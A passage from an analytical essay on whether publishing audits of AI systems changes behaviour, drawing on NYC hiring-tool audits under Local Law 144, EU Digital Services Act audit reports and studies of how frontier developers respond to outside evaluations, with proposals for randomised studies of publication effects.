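A larger collection of reports makes it possible to check whether companies fixed the problems that audits found. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours finding 44 reports, covering 116 audits, that employers and software companies had published by early November 2024. Of those audits, 53% included at least one ratio below 0.80. That figure may be consistent with the nine low ratios out of 386, because each audit contains many ratios and is counted if even one is low.

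The collection can't show whether employers improved their software. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 but 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of them. Some companies overwrote the old report by posting the new one at the same web address. The reports often omitted the software's version number, and some of the 2024 audits seemed to use data from the same period as the previous year's audits. If a ratio rose from 0.75 to 0.85, a reader could not tell whether the software had improved, the applicants had changed or the auditor had used different data.

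Even a single year's ratio can be misleading, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose an employer's software recommends 300 of 1,000 men and 270 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.90, and another 200 applicants did not state their sex. If all 200 were women and the software rejected every one, the women's rate would be 270 out of 1,200, or 22.5%, and the ratio would be 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80, though they accept that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the applicants with missing data resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

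Some audits had little connection to actual hiring. The law allows auditors to use test data if an employer has too few real applicants, and in at least one case the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Such an audit may satisfy the requirement to publish, but it doesn't identify any problem for the employer to fix.

### Checking the enforcers

The city did little to correct these problems. New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the department responsible for the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one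 problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

The department didn't use its workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including handling complaints better and using interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. It also has a new commissioner, more money and more staff. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, predicts more aggressive enforcement in general and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

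Employers could decide that they were exempt from Local Law 144, complaints often did not reach the department, and the department missed most of the potential faults in the reports it read. The low rate of posting is therefore a poor guide to what compulsory publication could achieve under a tighter law with competent enforcement.

### The first audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Commission decides which large online platforms must publish audit reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, so a missing report is an obvious violation. The platforms published their first reports in late 2024, along with their plans for dealing with the auditors' criticisms.

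The overall audit opinions are of little use for measuring change because, under the Commission's rules, a negative conclusion on any one obligation makes the whole opinion negative. A platform that fails ten obligations one year and fixes nine of them by the next will get a negative opinion both times. To find the fixes, a reader has to compare the auditors' conclusions on each obligation from year to year. The platform's plan to make changes is not evidence that it made them.

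The effect of the audits is also hard to separate from that of the Commission's investigations into several of the same platforms. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case about a version of TikTok that rewarded people for watching videos, and by August TikTok had promised to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU permanently. This substantial change happened before TikTok's first audit report came out, and an investigation with the threat of a large fine is enough to explain it.

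### How frontier developers respond

Outside evaluators have published a great deal about frontier models, but it is often unclear what developers did in response. Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for public evidence of a response in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026. They collected 449 reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, dated March 2023 to August 2026. Most such reports describe evaluations rather than audits in the strict sense.

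The reports contained 1,120 findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were unfavourable, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that might be a safety hazard under developers' own published frameworks. Of those 211, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response. A response counted only if the company announced a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding.

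Developers may have acted on some of these 154 findings (86% of the 179), since a company can fix a fault without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the evaluator. If developers quietly fixed half of them, they would have dealt with 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%. The researchers also had to judge which findings were significant and which responses were proportionate, and a developer might disagree with some of those judgements.

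Some repairs become public. For example, OpenAI widened its internal monitoring after an outside review in 2026. One case can show that a review can prompt a repair, but not how often this happens.

The 86% figure is troubling for accountability even if many of the repairs took place. Customers can't tell whether an unannounced repair took place, and other developers can't learn from it. The Belfer Center found that policymakers had taken up only 40 of the 211 findings, and just one of those cases involved binding action.

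The Belfer Center recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, checking repairs and following up, modelled on the oversight of food, medicines, energy, transport and finance. Following up at least lets the public see when problems remain unfixed. In August 2026, New York's comptroller reported that the city had only partially implemented recommendations made in 2023 about its own use of AI (McDonough, 2026, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*). The city is a government rather than a company, and no comparable official does follow-up checks on frontier developers.

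### Does the prospect of publication deter companies?

Deterrence is hard to observe because when it works, there is no fault for an auditor to find. The best evidence comes from outside AI. In the Gujarat experiment, plants cut their pollution after researchers made the auditors more honest. But those auditors reported to a regulator that could shut a plant down, so the result is evidence about enforcement more than publicity.

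The results for Amazon and Kairos suggest that publicity alone is a limited deterrent. Both companies sold similar software and could read about their competitors' poor results in February 2018. Six months later, Amazon's product still misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%. Microsoft and Megvii had made large improvements in about six months, so Amazon and Kairos had roughly enough time to do the same. They may have begun work that was not yet finished, but the fear of being named next had not been enough to make them catch up by then.

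Local Law 144 changed the behavior of at least one employer. *Null Compliance* describes an employer that said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. This may have protected applicants from a biased tool. It may equally have deprived them of a fair one, since the employer could have been avoiding the expense of an audit or the risk of publishing it. The recruiters who replaced the software may have been no less biased, and no law required anyone to audit them.

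The prospect of publishing audit findings, like the risk of lawsuits, can deter companies from looking for faults in their own systems. A company that suspects its software is biased may find it cheapest not to audit it, unless the law punishes a missing audit more severely than a bad one. There is currently better evidence that companies avoid publishing when enforcement is weak than that they improve their AI systems because they expect to publish.

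### Do readers trust companies more?

An audit report can affect trust only if people find it and understand it, and few job applicants are likely to do either. The students looking for audit reports in New York clicked through an average of 19 web pages per search and often found nothing. Employers mixed the reports with privacy notices, financial audits and statements about diversity. Of the documents that students thought might be audit reports, only 31% were. None of the 13 distinct reports explained its results well enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply.

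More people probably read companies' claims about their audits than the audits themselves. Gerchick and colleagues found a software company that said its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor passed tools even when it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool in any respect. Anyone who trusted these companies more as a result was responding to the existence of an audit, not to good evidence.

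Independence seems to matter to outsiders. Verma and colleagues cite research suggesting that the public and other outsiders do not regard companies' internal audits as credible or independent. But an external audit won't necessarily make people trust a company. They may doubt the external auditor too, or the audit may reveal reasons to trust the company less, as Facebook's civil rights audit did.

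Related experiments have found that signs of outside approval can raise trust. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people and found that a label certifying an AI system increased their trust in it and their willingness to use it. But the systems were imagined and the label conveyed only approval, so the survey could not test how people react to a mixed or unfavourable report about a real company.

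Higher trust alone would not show that publishing audits helps readers judge a company. To test whether it does, a researcher could show one group a thorough audit of a company, another group a shallow audit of the same company, and a third group no audit. If 40% of people trusted the company without an audit and 60% did after reading either report, the audits would have raised trust without improving readers' judgment. If trust rose to 60% after the thorough audit but stayed near 40% after the shallow one, readers would be using the evidence. None of the studies of Gender Shades, Local Law 144 or frontier evaluations measured this, so they don't support the claim that publishing audits makes people trust AI companies, or trust the right ones.

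### Companies that agree to audits may be different

Comparing audited and unaudited developers can make audits look effective even when they have no effect, because careful developers may be more willing to be audited. Suppose ten careful developers each have one serious incident a year and ten careless ones each have three. If all the careful developers accept audits, all the careless ones refuse, and the audits change nothing, the audited developers will still have a third as many incidents as the others. A researcher who only compared the two groups would wrongly credit the audits for the difference.

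The bias can also go the other way, because auditors discover incidents that would otherwise have stayed hidden, which may make audited developers appear more dangerous than unaudited ones. A developer might also agree to an audit after a scandal to repair its reputation. Its record would probably improve even without the audit, since few companies have two major scandals in a row.

Developers also influence which evaluations the public hears about. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, of which 68% were internal. The same few outside organisations appear in several developers' cards, and some have received money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. A study of the effects of outside evaluation that relied on system cards would therefore cover only the evaluations that developers chose to cite, from a small group of evaluators.

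Random selection would solve much of this problem, as it did in Gujarat. An auditor could test 20 hiring products without asking the companies' permission, send each company its own results, and immediately name ten of them, chosen at random, in public. After six months, the auditor would test all 20 again and publish all the results. Because every company would know about its faults, any extra improvement among the first ten would be due to publicity. Some applicants would face biased software for six months without a public warning, so the auditor would have to immediately disclose any fault too serious to withhold.

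There are too few frontier developers for such an experiment, but many findings about them. Evaluators who already give developers time to fix problems before publication could randomly assign less dangerous findings to be published after 30 or 90 days, and record when each problem was fixed. If developers fixed the problems in the 30-day group much sooner, the publication date would be the likely reason, regardless of which companies had agreed to take part.
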